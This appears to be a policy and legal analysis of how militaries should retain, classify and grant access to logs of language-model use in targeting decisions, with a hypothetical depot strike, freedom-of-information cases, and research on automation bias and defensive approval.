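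### How soon an agency may destroy a record

A transitory record, such as a message arranging a meeting, is one that the agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days. An intermediary record exists only to help create another record, as when staff copy the figures in a spreadsheet into a report. Under the rules, as the Archives summarises them in AC 11.2026, agencies can destroy transitory records when they no longer need them, and intermediary records once the later record exists. The 180 days are not a minimum, so an agency can destroy a transitory record after an hour if it has no further use for it.

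The schedule behind this summary, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), is stricter. Staff must keep an intermediary record until the final record exists or they no longer need the earlier one for business, whichever is later. Neither transitory nor intermediary records include anything the agency needs as evidence of decision-making. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) also excludes early versions whose comments or annotations show decision-making and are missing from the final record. An officer who had read only the August memorandum could easily delete a draft that the schedule protects.

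### The Army's order to keep everything

The Army had gone much further a year before the Archives' memorandum. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), which its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, issued on 26 August 2025, requires the owners of AI systems to make sure that "all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content" are "retained as official records". They must capture the input, the output and each round of revision in a form that can be traced and audited. Garciga had told Breaking Defense (2025) that summer that the Army had to protect the public's right to know as it adopted commercial models.

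The two memoranda conflict in the case of the employee with the abandoned white paper. The Archives would let her delete her questions as non-records, while the Army's sentence about "all user interactions" would make them official records. But the Army also tells the same system owners to store prompts and outputs as "potential records" and to identify which of them qualify, based on content, context and purpose, which implies that not every interaction is a record.

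The easiest way to reconcile the memoranda is to treat the Army's as an order to capture everything and decide later what counts as a record. The Archives does not object to agencies keeping non-records. An Army lawyer could also argue that the order itself makes every interaction a record. The second half of the statutory test depends on what an agency preserves or judges worth preserving, and the Archives accepts that an agency should treat material as a record once the agency decides it has a legal or business need to keep it. The argument is weakest for audit trails, because the Archives says that keeping material does not by itself make it a record. Until someone settles the point, the Army would be safer keeping captured prompts unless an approved schedule allows their deletion.

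The Army memorandum appears to be still in force. It lasts until the Army supersedes or rescinds it, and there is no sign that the Army has done either. The U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Privacy and Cybersecurity Training Frequency* (2026) reduced that training to once every five years. This makes part of the memorandum's paragraph on annual training out of date but does not affect the duty to capture prompts. AC 11.2026 doesn't cancel that duty either, since an agency may keep more than the law requires.

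A bigger weakness is that the order covers few systems. It applies to Army headquarters, commands, the National Guard and the Reserve, and it assigns duties to a system's owner, not its user. The Defense Department runs GenAI.mil, so an Army planner may well be using a tool whose owner is outside the Army's authority. The order also doesn't cover Central Command, the joint headquarters that ran the campaign against Iran, though Central Command's Army component is on the distribution list.

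### The depot, item by item

Suppose the depot's headquarters belongs to the Army and uses a chat tool that the Army owns, so that both memoranda apply.

| Item | Status under the Archives' rules | Under the Army's order | Earliest deletion under the Archives' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probably a record if the tool saved it, because the planner used it for official work | Capture and keep | Once the estimate is final |
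| First output | Probably a record, because most of it went into the estimate | Capture and keep | With the estimate, or at once if it is only an uncirculated draft |
| Deleted warning | Same status as the output that contains it; the log entry for the deletion is probably not a record yet | Survives in the captured output; the order may not reach the deletion itself | The log entry can go at any time |
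| Final estimate | A record | A record | When the schedule for such estimates allows |

A neutral prompt is the least important item. "Summarise the intelligence on the depot" was no longer needed once the summary existed, so it is probably an intermediary record. If the planner had instead asked for evidence that the depot stored rockets, the wording would help explain the estimate, so the exclusion for evidence of decision-making should protect the prompt.

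Lawyers would disagree about whether the first output is a record. The better view is that it is, because the planner used it for official business by putting most of its text into an estimate on which the commander relied. The planner's lawyer would argue that it was a preliminary draft nobody else saw, so it fails the circulation test and the planner could have deleted it at 09:22. If the answer is still unclear, the regulations require staff to treat the output as a record. The output also doesn't fit comfortably in the intermediary category. The model's warning about its sources is not itself a human decision, but comparing the output with the estimate shows what the planner decided to leave out.

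The planner might also describe the cut as just editing. The *Reference Guide* from Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative agency, lets staff throw away drafts that contain only corrections or changes of style. Staff should keep drafts that received substantive annotations during circulation if these concern high-level decisions, and a strike on one depot may not be high-level enough. Shortening a text to fit a page feels like a change of style, even when it removes the only statement that two of the four sources are the same report.

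An investigator would most want to prove the deletion, but its record has the least protection. The Archives would probably treat the log entry as part of an unused audit trail. The Army's order is about AI systems, so it may not cover the deletion if the planner made it in a word processor.

### Lawful destruction before an inquiry

Suppose the headquarters treats the whole chat as an intermediary record. The commander approves the estimate at 10:03:40, an automatic clean-up deletes the chat that night, and the strike takes place the next day. Eight months later, a relief organisation reports that the depot was a grain store and that people were working there. The inquiry finds a confident, signed estimate with four sources, but not the warning, which was deleted with the chat. On the stricter reading of the schedule, the staff misapplied it, but they could reasonably argue that they followed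 it.

Inquiries began much sooner after the school strike in Minab, and nobody has reported that the military destroyed any logs. But the 180th day after the strike was 27 August 2026, and the UN mission did not publish its finding of American responsibility until September. Staff decide whether to keep a transitory record according to their own office's needs, and an office rarely needs more records about a target it considers finished.

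Agency lawyers or a court can issue a preservation order, which requires staff to keep everything relevant to a dispute, whether or not it is a federal record. The order can stop deletions once someone has a reason to ask for it, but it cannot restore what has already been deleted. From 11 to 15 March 2025, for example, senior officials discussed strikes in Yemen on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The watchdog group American Oversight sued on 25 March, and two days later Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to make their best efforts to preserve the messages. In June he held that they had probably violated the Federal Records Act and ordered agency heads to report messages still at risk of deletion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. He declined to order them to recover messages that had already disappeared,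 as OPB's *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages* (2025) reported.

That lawsuit was unusually quick because the press learned of the chat almost at once. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes another Signal group, made up of the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That group deleted its messages every eight hours, so nobody outside it could have obtained a court order in time to save them.

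An agency-specific schedule would protect logs from the start. The Defense Department could ask the Archives to approve a separate category, with a fixed retention period, for exchanges that feed into estimates, target files or orders. Five years would be a reasonable minimum because it matches the time limit for most court-martial offences, though murder has no limit. Solomon proposes the same period for a central log. Approval may take a long time, but an agency cannot lawfully destroy unscheduled records in the meantime.

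A retention schedule also has to apply when software changes. The U.S. Army's *Army Records Management for Decommissioning Systems* (2025) requires the Army to preserve the electronic business information in its systems according to a retention schedule, including when it shuts a system down. Maven changed language models within months in 2026. Without a similar rule in a department-wide schedule, exchanges with a retired model could be lost when the application that held them is shut down.

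Software could also freeze the relevant entries automatically when someone reports civilian harm. The freeze would cover the target file, every model exchange that fed into it and every later edit, and it would last until any inquiry had ended. Reports from journalists, relief organisations or the United Nations would have to trigger it too, so that a unit under suspicion could not delay the freeze by failing to register a report. Because a freeze cannot recover entries deleted before the report arrives, it makes most sense as an addition to the five-year minimum, for cases that run longer.

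The Pentagon already has an equally blunt rule for mobile devices. A U.S. Army (2025) memorandum recounts that in August 2022 the deputy secretary of defense ordered all parts of the department to save all user data from these devices when staff hand them in. Staff do not have to decide first which messages are records.

### Freedom-of-information requests for prompts

The public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Army's order confirms that this includes prompts and outputs that qualify as records. Secrecy exemptions would block most requests for a targeting log, and another exemption protects internal discussion before a decision. Two American states have tested similar protections on ChatGPT histories.

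In September 2025 Josh Wood asked the city government of Louisville, Kentucky, for all the ChatGPT sessions that the mayor's staff had used for work since January. The city refused, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal. The attorney general's office compared prompts to the notes that an employee makes before drafting, which Kentucky law exempts. It considered outputs to be preliminary drafts, which are also exempt, because city policy requires a person to review every output. Wood had argued that writing to ChatGPT is like corresponding with someone outside government, but the office replied that the city was using a software tool.

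This decision's weakness is that it depends on the city's policy rather than on what the reviewers do. By the same reasoning, the depot summary would be a preliminary draft because someone was supposed to review it, even if nobody did. An agency could protect all its outputs from disclosure by adopting a review policy and ignoring it. But the office added that an output could sometimes record a final action, and its reliance on the policy suggests that a city without one might have lost.

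Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records also largely sided with officials, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). The broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs and received one, from a pilot programme. In that log, an employee asked for a summary of an article on housing and then for more detail. The governor's new housing plan used similar language, but the administration said the summary had not meaningfully influenced it. An outsider with one log has no good way to check that claim. Washington State has a more open law, and a reporter there obtained thousands of pages of local officials' chats.

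Britain's Information Commissioner's Office takes a broader view than Kentucky's attorney general of what people can request. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* advises public bodies that FOI law covers both prompts and outputs if staff used the AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the body must search it when a request covers them, though it can still refuse the request on other grounds. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) confirmed that it held four ministers' official exchanges with AI systems, but withheld them because the request was too burdensome.

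### Text that only the vendor holds

Some exchanges are stored only on the supplier's computers. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" an output that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless someone downloads or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. On that reading, a planner who reads an answer on a commercial website and closes the page may leave no federal record of it.

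A prompt could meet the first half of the test even if the answer to it does not, because the planner wrote the prompt. Under the regulations, an agency "makes" information when its staff create and record it in the course of their duties, whatever the method. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* applies North Carolina's law in much the same way and treats work prompts as public records. That law has no second condition about preservation, so meeting the first is enough.

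Whether a chat history is a federal record may depend more on the contract than on where the server is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, data that a contractor creates for the government's use are federal records if they are delivered to the government or fall under its legal control. Agencies must also write ownership and delivery of the necessary records into their contracts. A contract that gives the department control of GenAI.mil's chat histories would bring them under this rule even if a supplier stores them. A planner's personal account has no such contract, but at the state level, the Washington Secretary of State's *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) states that officials who use a personal AI account for agency business are creating public records.

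Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took a similar position when someone requested the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state. The history mixed private and official questions, and the department considered that it held only the material relating to its own functions.

### British military records

In Britain, the Public Records Act 1958 covers the records of government departments, including the Ministry of Defence and the forces under it. Unlike the American definition, the Act does not require a record to be worth preserving. Officials judge that later, when they select some records for permanent preservation and may destroy the rest. A British planner's saved chat would therefore be a public record from the start, and the only dispute would be how long to keep it.

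British Army units on operations also have to compile an operational record, the successor to the war diary, for the Army's historical branch. The US Army regulation *AR 25–400–2* (2022) has a chapter on wartime and contingency records. Historians and investigators rely on such files because units compile them without waiting for a complaint. This practice suits exchanges with language models well, and the Information Commissioner's advice to move official AI content into a records system with set retention periods supports it.

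A British headquarters could still lose the depot warning if its staff filed the approved estimate in the operational record but left the chat in the tool. The tool's settings would then determine how long the warning was kept.

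## Classification and who may read the logs

Most of a log about targeting would be classified, so the officer investigating the depot might not be able to read all of it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the basis for American classification rules. It sets three levels according to the harm that releasing the information would probably cause to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Defense Department manuals give the daily procedures for applying the order.

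### How a log becomes classified

A prompt that quotes a Secret report is also Secret. Copying a passage doesn't change its classification level, so copies of retrieved documents in the log keep the level of the originals.

Outputs are harder to classify because a summary uses new words. Restating classified information in a new form is called derivative classification. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), whoever creates such a text must mark it, and the official who signs it is mainly responsible for getting the marking right. They must check the markings on the sources or a classification guide, which lists what is secret in a particular programme and at what level, rather than rely on memory or rules of thumb. A paraphrase may need a different classification level from its source. A language model could suggest a marking, but a person would have to take responsibility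 for it.

A writer who draws on several classified sources must also attach a list of them. If the depot reports are classified, the rules already require the estimate to include a list of A, B, C and D, but not a note that B and D overlap.

The deleted warning may be the most sensitive line in the log. *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), a Department of Defense manual on writing classification guides, treats the evaluation of a sensitive source as always classified. Suppose D came from a secret agent and B from an allied intelligence service. A warning that they repeat the same report would reveal that the ally relies on the same agent. A planner might have a good reason to cut such a warning, since more people could then read the estimate.

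The same manual also advises classifying an intelligence requirement (a request for information) when it reveals what the requester doesn't know and why it matters. An enemy who read a prompt asking whether anyone has seen rockets at the depot since May would learn that the headquarters isn't sure.

### Three unclassified entries that disclose a strike

Individually harmless pieces of information can become classified when combined, which is called classification by compilation. The Mack Institute gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may need no protection alone but could need a great deal once it is combined with the date, the location and the satellite's orbit.

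Suppose the depot's headquarters uses GenAI.mil for routine questions, and its log for one Tuesday afternoon contains these invented entries:

| User | Request | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Convert the depot's street address to grid coordinates | The position of a building on public maps |
| Weather officer | Give the moonset and forecast wind for Thursday night | An interest in Thursday's weather |
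| Press officer | Draft a statement about an air strike on a supply site, with place and date left blank | That the office keeps templates ready |

An enemy who knows that the three officers work together and typed these requests within an hour can guess that the headquarters plans to bomb the depot on Thursday night.

The Obama administration's order allows classification by compilation if the combined items reveal an association that they don't reveal separately and that meets the normal standards for secrecy. The depot entries meet both conditions, because no single entry reveals the plan and military plans are one of the order's categories. An official with the authority to classify still has to make that decision and record it in a guide. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, that official can't classify a log merely because it holds a lot of information in one place, and has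 to be able to describe the damage that disclosing it would cause.

Classification guides written for aircraft or operations may contain little about chat logs. A Pentagon task force on generative AI was drafting a guide for language models in early 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024).

The depot entries would also be on the wrong network. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) bars classified information from GenAI.mil. Even if every officer obeyed that rule, the log would still contain a secret. The task identifier makes this worse, because an auditor needs it to follow a decision from program to program, but a spy could use it to find which entries belong together. One solution is to keep the table of identifiers on a classified network and the entries on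 the ordinary one.

A secret that arises from compiling details of a planned strike doesn't last long. Officials have to set a date or event for declassification, and the obvious event is the strike itself, after which the enemy knows its time and place. When an investigator arrives eight months later, compilation should no longer be a reason to refuse access, although the sources may still be secret.

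### Need-to-know and compartments

To read a Top Secret document, a person needs a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know as well as a Top Secret clearance. A need-to-know means that they need the particular information for an authorised government task. Some intelligence is held in compartments, and its readers must sign a further agreement. Special access programs, which protect exceptionally vulnerable information, also require their own agreement, and under the Department of Defense's general manual their members must consent to random polygraph examinations.

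*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq has no legitimate reason to read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. An AI assistant that could search everything would let the analyst ask for those agents' names. Secure systems therefore search only the documents the user is allowed to see.

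A log collects what many users with different permissions saw, so an investigator may not be cleared to read all of it. The officer investigating the depot may have clearance for the operation and for reports A, B and C, but not for D, which belongs to a compartment. The officer gets entry 3 with part of the warning blacked out and can't tell which report B repeats. The officer can argue that an investigation is an authorised task and that D is essential to it, but the people who control the compartment may disagree.

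Even the office that oversees classification across the government can have limited access to a special access program. The head of a department may restrict that access to the office's director and one employee, or to the director alone.

The Obama administration's classification order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. The rule concerns the purpose of classification, so a log that embarrasses the commander can still be secret if releasing it would also expose an intelligence agent. People who hold classified information can challenge its classification without retribution, but an investigator who has never received the entry can't. It would help if the software marked each entry, and each passage within it, with its own classification level, so that one compartmented line didn't restrict access to the rest of the log.

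### The commander, the investigator and defence counsel

Commanders can get access most easily, since they have authority over the headquarters and need the information to decide. But they may not be cleared for every compartment. The depot's commander, for example, might not have been cleared to read the warning even if the planner had left it in. In such cases, commanders usually receive a sanitised summary or a temporary briefing into the compartment. When a commander's own conduct is in question, it makes sense to limit their access to what they saw at the time, so that they can't fit their account to the rest of the log.

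A command investigator gets access through the letter of appointment, which works well only inside the command. The order treats the whole Defense Department as one agency for most sharing, but if report D came from the CIA and is marked as requiring the CIA's consent to share, the appointing commander can't override that. The investigator may have to accept a summary from the compartment's security officer, and the final report may put the secret parts in a separate annex. Appointing someone who already has access to the compartment would avoid much of this.

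Defence counsel at a court-martial can demand relevant evidence, but they need clearances to see classified material. The government can also claim a privilege for classified information under Military Rule of Evidence 505. The judge can then examine the material in private and approve a redacted version, a summary or a formal admission of the relevant facts. Any substitute must leave the accused with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the government still withholds something the defence must have, the judge's remedies include dismissing the charges. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual expects the official who classified the information to be ready to describe in writing, for the court, the damage that disclosure could cause.

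Suppose prosecutors charge the planner with dereliction of duty for cutting the warning. The defence wants the morning's other estimates, to show that the planner cut a dozen caveats to fit each estimate on a page. An admission that this happened would probably be enough. If the defence argues instead that the warning looked like boilerplate, however, the court needs to see the wording of the other warnings, which a summary would leave out.

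Lawyers' use of language models creates another access problem. DeLaCerda points out in *Large Language Models* that prosecutors and defence lawyers serve in the same legal corps and should not see each other's prompts. A system approved for sensitive information may still let other military users see earlier inputs, so an administrator who retrieves "all entries about the depot" for the prosecution could reveal the defence's strategy.

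### The inspector general and Congress

The Defense Department's inspector general has a statutory right to the department's records and doesn't need the commander's permission to see them. The secretary of defense can stop an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if this is necessary to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to committees of Congress. In less serious disputes, a small team with special access usually does the review instead and writes a classified report and a public summary.

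Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. Committees can request or subpoena the log, though the executive branch often responds slowly or offers a briefing instead. For the most sensitive special access programs, the secretary can limit reporting to the leaders of the defence committees. The minority party has less power to obtain the log because it generally can't issue subpoenas alone. In October 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the ranking members of two House committees, who lead the minority on each, had asked for a closed-door briefing on document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity.

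A briefing is a poor substitute for a log. The members can learn from it what the headquarters concluded about the depot, but they can't compare the output with the estimate unless someone brings both documents.

### Allies, vendors and tribunals

An ally might want the log because its aircraft dropped the bombs or because its people died. The department can share classified information with a foreign government under a statute, a presidential direction, or rules and agreements on foreign disclosure, but it needs the originating agency's consent to share some documents. An ally can more easily get a version that is written for release to partners and omits the sources. If report B came from the ally, American officials also have to protect it at the level the ally requires, so they may be unable to show it to other readers.

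Several companies usually share the role of vendor. German explains that when Claude ran on classified networks, Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the platform and the cloud that hosted it. Anthropic's access to a prompt would therefore have depended on those arrangements as well as its own contract. A company engineer needs a contractual reason, a clearance and a need-to-know to read military prompts. The engineer could investigate most faults using an error report that omits the prompt's text, or an invented prompt that causes the same error.

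Less secure arrangements require more trust in the provider. German warns that documents given to a commercial model can end up in training data or in temporary storage that the provider may be able to see. A model trained on prompts can repeat them to someone who never opened the originals, and no access log would record that disclosure. The Decoder reported in March that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train models on classified data, with the department keeping ownership and company staff needing clearances. Those conditions don't by themselves stop a trained model from repeating one compartment's secrets to users in another.

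Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill covering AI contractors with deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and report unauthorised access to data or models. A headquarters would also want a list of the contractor's employees who can lawfully read its prompts.

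International tribunals are in the weakest position to obtain logs. The American order counts international organisations as foreign governments, so giving them a log requires the same kind of authority as giving it to an ally. The United States hasn't joined the International Criminal Court, and a 2002 law largely forbids American agencies to cooperate with it. Where states do cooperate, the court's rules allow summaries, redactions and private hearings. In 1997, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that Croatia couldn't withhold documents simply by invoking national security, but that judges could inspect sensitive ones in private. The Security Council created that tribunal, and the United States could veto the creation of another.

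### The log as an intelligence target

The security objection to central logging is strong. A headquarters' prompts show what its planners intend, what they don't know and which sources they doubt. An enemy who obtained the logs could learn all this without stealing thousands of documents and working out how they fit together. DeLaCerda cites a commercial example. In January 2025, researchers found a database of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek exposed online, with more than a million records that included users' inputs.

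Insiders may be the greater danger. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents on the chat platform Discord, had broad access because he helped maintain a computer network. A central log would also need maintenance staff with broad access.

Many secure systems avoid the risk by erasing questions and answers when a session ends, according to German. That protects the depot's sources, but it also destroys the warning before anyone can investigate. There are ways to keep the log and still reduce the danger:

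- Separate storage keeps each compartment's entries on its own network, with only an index in the centre. A thief who breaks into one store gets one part. Investigators have to collect the pieces, which takes longer.
- Encryption makes a stolen copy unreadable without the key. The key can be split among the command, the inspector general and a records office so that any two can open the log. The command then can't read it alone, and can't block an inquiry by refusing its part. Encryption does little against a spy who is authorised to read the text, and losing the keys destroys the log.
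- Logged access records everyone who opens an entry, in a second log with different administrators. It mostly catches people after they have read something, and only if someone checks it.
- Published hashes let the public verify a later disclosure without seeing the text now.

Anyone can hash a guess and compare it with a published hash, so a short entry such as "Approved" would be easy to identify. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret until disclosure. A burst of new hashes could also reveal that an operation was about to begin. To avoid this, the department could publish one combined hash at the same hour every day.

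These measures don't remove the risk, but a spy who can read the targeting network can already steal target files and orders. The log would also show the spy any recorded doubts and the connections between documents, so the added danger is greatest when one office gathers entries from many headquarters. Separate storage with a small central index therefore seems better than the single store Solomon proposes.

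### Whether a secret log gives any accountability

A log can provide some accountability even if nobody outside the command can read it, if accountability includes internal discipline. A commander could use the depot log to discipline the planner or clear a junior officer of blame without publishing anything.

The claim is much stronger when the commander is at fault, because the commander may also appoint the investigator, control the log and decide what to do with the findings. Giving the inspector general independent access to the log partly solves this problem, because someone outside the command can find out what happened and report it to people with power over the commander.

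Public answerability requires more, because officials have to explain a decision to people who can reject the explanation, including voters and the families of the dead. An inspector general could state that the commander never saw the warning, but the public would have to take that on trust. The Minab inquiry is still unpublished, so any Maven log it used has so far helped the Pentagon understand the strike but has not helped outsiders judge it.

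The logs could be published much later. Under the Department of Defense's general manual, records of permanent historical value are normally declassified by the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless officials act to keep them secret. For a record from February 2026, that is 31 December 2051. But a log with a five-year retention period would be gone by 2031, leaving nothing to check against a published hash. Logs of strikes that kill civilians should therefore be permanent records, even if the rest are not.

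## Whether logging encourages defensive approval

One objection to logging is that officers who know an inspector general may later read their entries would stop checking the model's advice and approve it in whatever form best protects them from blame. The depot commander's 90-second approval might be an example of this defensive rubber-stamping, but the log would look the same if the commander had signed quickly for some other reason.

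A commander with automation bias follows the model's suggestions without checking them, or misses something the model left out, and believes the estimate is sound. A defensive commander may doubt the estimate but sign anyway, because agreeing with the model looks safer than objecting.

Trust can also be justified. If inspectors have checked 500 of the model's summaries and found 495 accurate, reading the next one quickly is sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less. This made them less likely to follow its mistakes, but it may also lead such people to underuse correct advice.

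Sometimes officers approve a system's advice simply because they are rushed. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. That is too little time to review much, even if an investigator might later think otherwise.

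The remedy depends on which of these is at work. More time would help a rushed officer but not a frightened one, and an officer whose trust is justified needs no remedy.

### The argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A log makes it visible whether an officer agreed with the model.
2. People blame an officer more for rejecting advice that proves right than for following advice that proves wrong.
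3. Officers expect this and act on it.
4. Officers therefore approve what the model recommends, and the recorded approval becomes a formality.

If any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although officers might still rubber-stamp for other reasons.

### What the log makes visible

Hospitals offer a precedent. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of an AI's findings on the images in their archives. A patient's lawyer can then see that the software marked a spot the radiologist dismissed.

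The objection that logging encourages defensive approval is strongest when the log records only the model's advice and the officer's decision. Such a log shows every disagreement, but it doesn't show whether an officer who approved the advice checked it carefully first. An officer who wants to stay out of trouble therefore has a good reason to agree. If the log also records which sources the officer opened, what they changed and how long they spent, reviewers can see careless approvals too, and agreeing is no longer automatically the safe choice.

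### Blame for rejecting advice that was right

The best evidence about blame comes from mock malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when they read nothing about AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the share siding with the patient was about 25 percentage points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI than when both had missed the bleed.

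Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and gave a cancer patient either the usual dose of a drug or five times that dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with participants who included 1,202 Americans.

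| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | What the doctor did | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | Followed wrong advice | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Usual | Five times usual | Rejected right advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Five times usual | Five times usual | Followed wrong advice | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Five times usual | Usual | Rejected right advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, participants scored those who had followed the AI 1.22 points higher than those who had not, at either dose. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points at either dose, about a third as large. The later study worded its question differently, so some of the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes.

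Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, who may be a better guide than lay jurors to how officers would judge other officers. The physicians were more lenient overall. When the doctor had given the usual dose, they rated following the AI only slightly higher than overruling it (6.03 against 5.79), and the difference was not statistically significant. They rated following the AI significantly higher when the doctor had given the high dose.

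People tend to blame a doctor more for overruling a correct machine, though the size of the effect varies a lot. It is less clear that this applies to targeting. In the brain-bleed case, the patient suffered the same harm whether or not the AI had noticed the bleed. In targeting, the harm depends on which mistake the officer makes. An officer who wrongly accepts a recommendation to strike may kill civilians, and journalists and satellite images may show it within days. Wrongly rejecting one leaves a depot standing, and usually nobody outside the headquarters finds out unless, say, rockets from that depot later kill soldiers.

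The radiology result probably applies to warnings. If a commander reads a model's warning that two sources are the same, strikes anyway and destroys a grain store, that commander is in much the same position as the radiologist who dismissed the AI's finding. A defensive commander would therefore follow warnings, perhaps too many of them. Agreeing with a recommendation to strike offers much less protection. After Minab, press accounts faulted some personnel for trusting Maven too much, and nobody seems to have faced criticism for trusting it too little.

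### Poor checking when nobody is to blame

People often approve bad automated advice even when they have nothing to fear. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks like those of an airline pilot. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

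The aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. These are omission errors, in which people overlook something because the aid didn't prompt them. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter followed it all six times. Following such a recommendation is a commission error.

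On average, the students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time, but they still followed it. They also gave more correct responses overall than the students without it, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so a headquarters that banned such aids because of these errors could easily end up making more mistakes.

These students faced no risk of a lawsuit or court-martial, yet their behaviour would look like rubber-stamping in a log, so it is hard to attribute careless approvals at a headquarters to fear of its log. The reported overconfidence in Maven, for example, seems more like automation bias, because the press accounts describe people who believed the system rather than people protecting themselves.

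### Whether reviewers act on expected blame

Radiologists may well act on the fear of blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror studies, said that several biases push radiologists to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". But the studies measured jurors' opinions, not what radiologists did. Tacconelli and colleagues think doctors don't mechanically track how others will judge their liability, and that the pressure may reach them indirectly through hospital policies and insurers.

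Psychologists have studied more generally how people behave when they expect to answer for a decision. Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher in the field, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into justifying it, which psychologists call bolstering. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment, tested for both responses and for a more useful one, in which people look for weaknesses in their own thinking before anyone else can.

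*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), the benefits of accountability were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience's views. Tetlock added in his interview that people must also respect the audience and not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

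A log partly meets these conditions. Officers know about it in advance, and they can't know what a future investigator will think. But they also answer to a superior who writes their evaluations and whose views they usually know. If the head of an office turns away work that nobody has run through AI, the staff can guess how he or she would react to an officer who keeps rejecting the output. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information their audience finds acceptable over the most accurate information. In such an office, the superior would cause the defensive approvals, and the log would matter mainly if the superior used it to count rejections.

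### Experiments with automated aids

The most direct evidence against the objection comes from a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. According to Cummings, participants in flight simulations who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors than those who did not, and performed better overall. The improvement came when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so a headquarters that holds its officers to account mainly for speed should not expect the same benefit.

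The result did not carry over to professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots of computerised airliners they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, did more checking. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Telling officers about a log may likewise make little difference, whether or not they already take the job seriously.

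Other results are weak or negative. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. This is fairly close to the difference between working with and without a log. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, including their scores, but not on how prepared they felt to justify themselves. With so few people and so many measures, this is only a hint that an audience can affect behaviour without being present. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a hiring experiment in which telling users about the AI's error rates and biases helped them choose better candidates, but stressing that they were responsible for the final decision did not.

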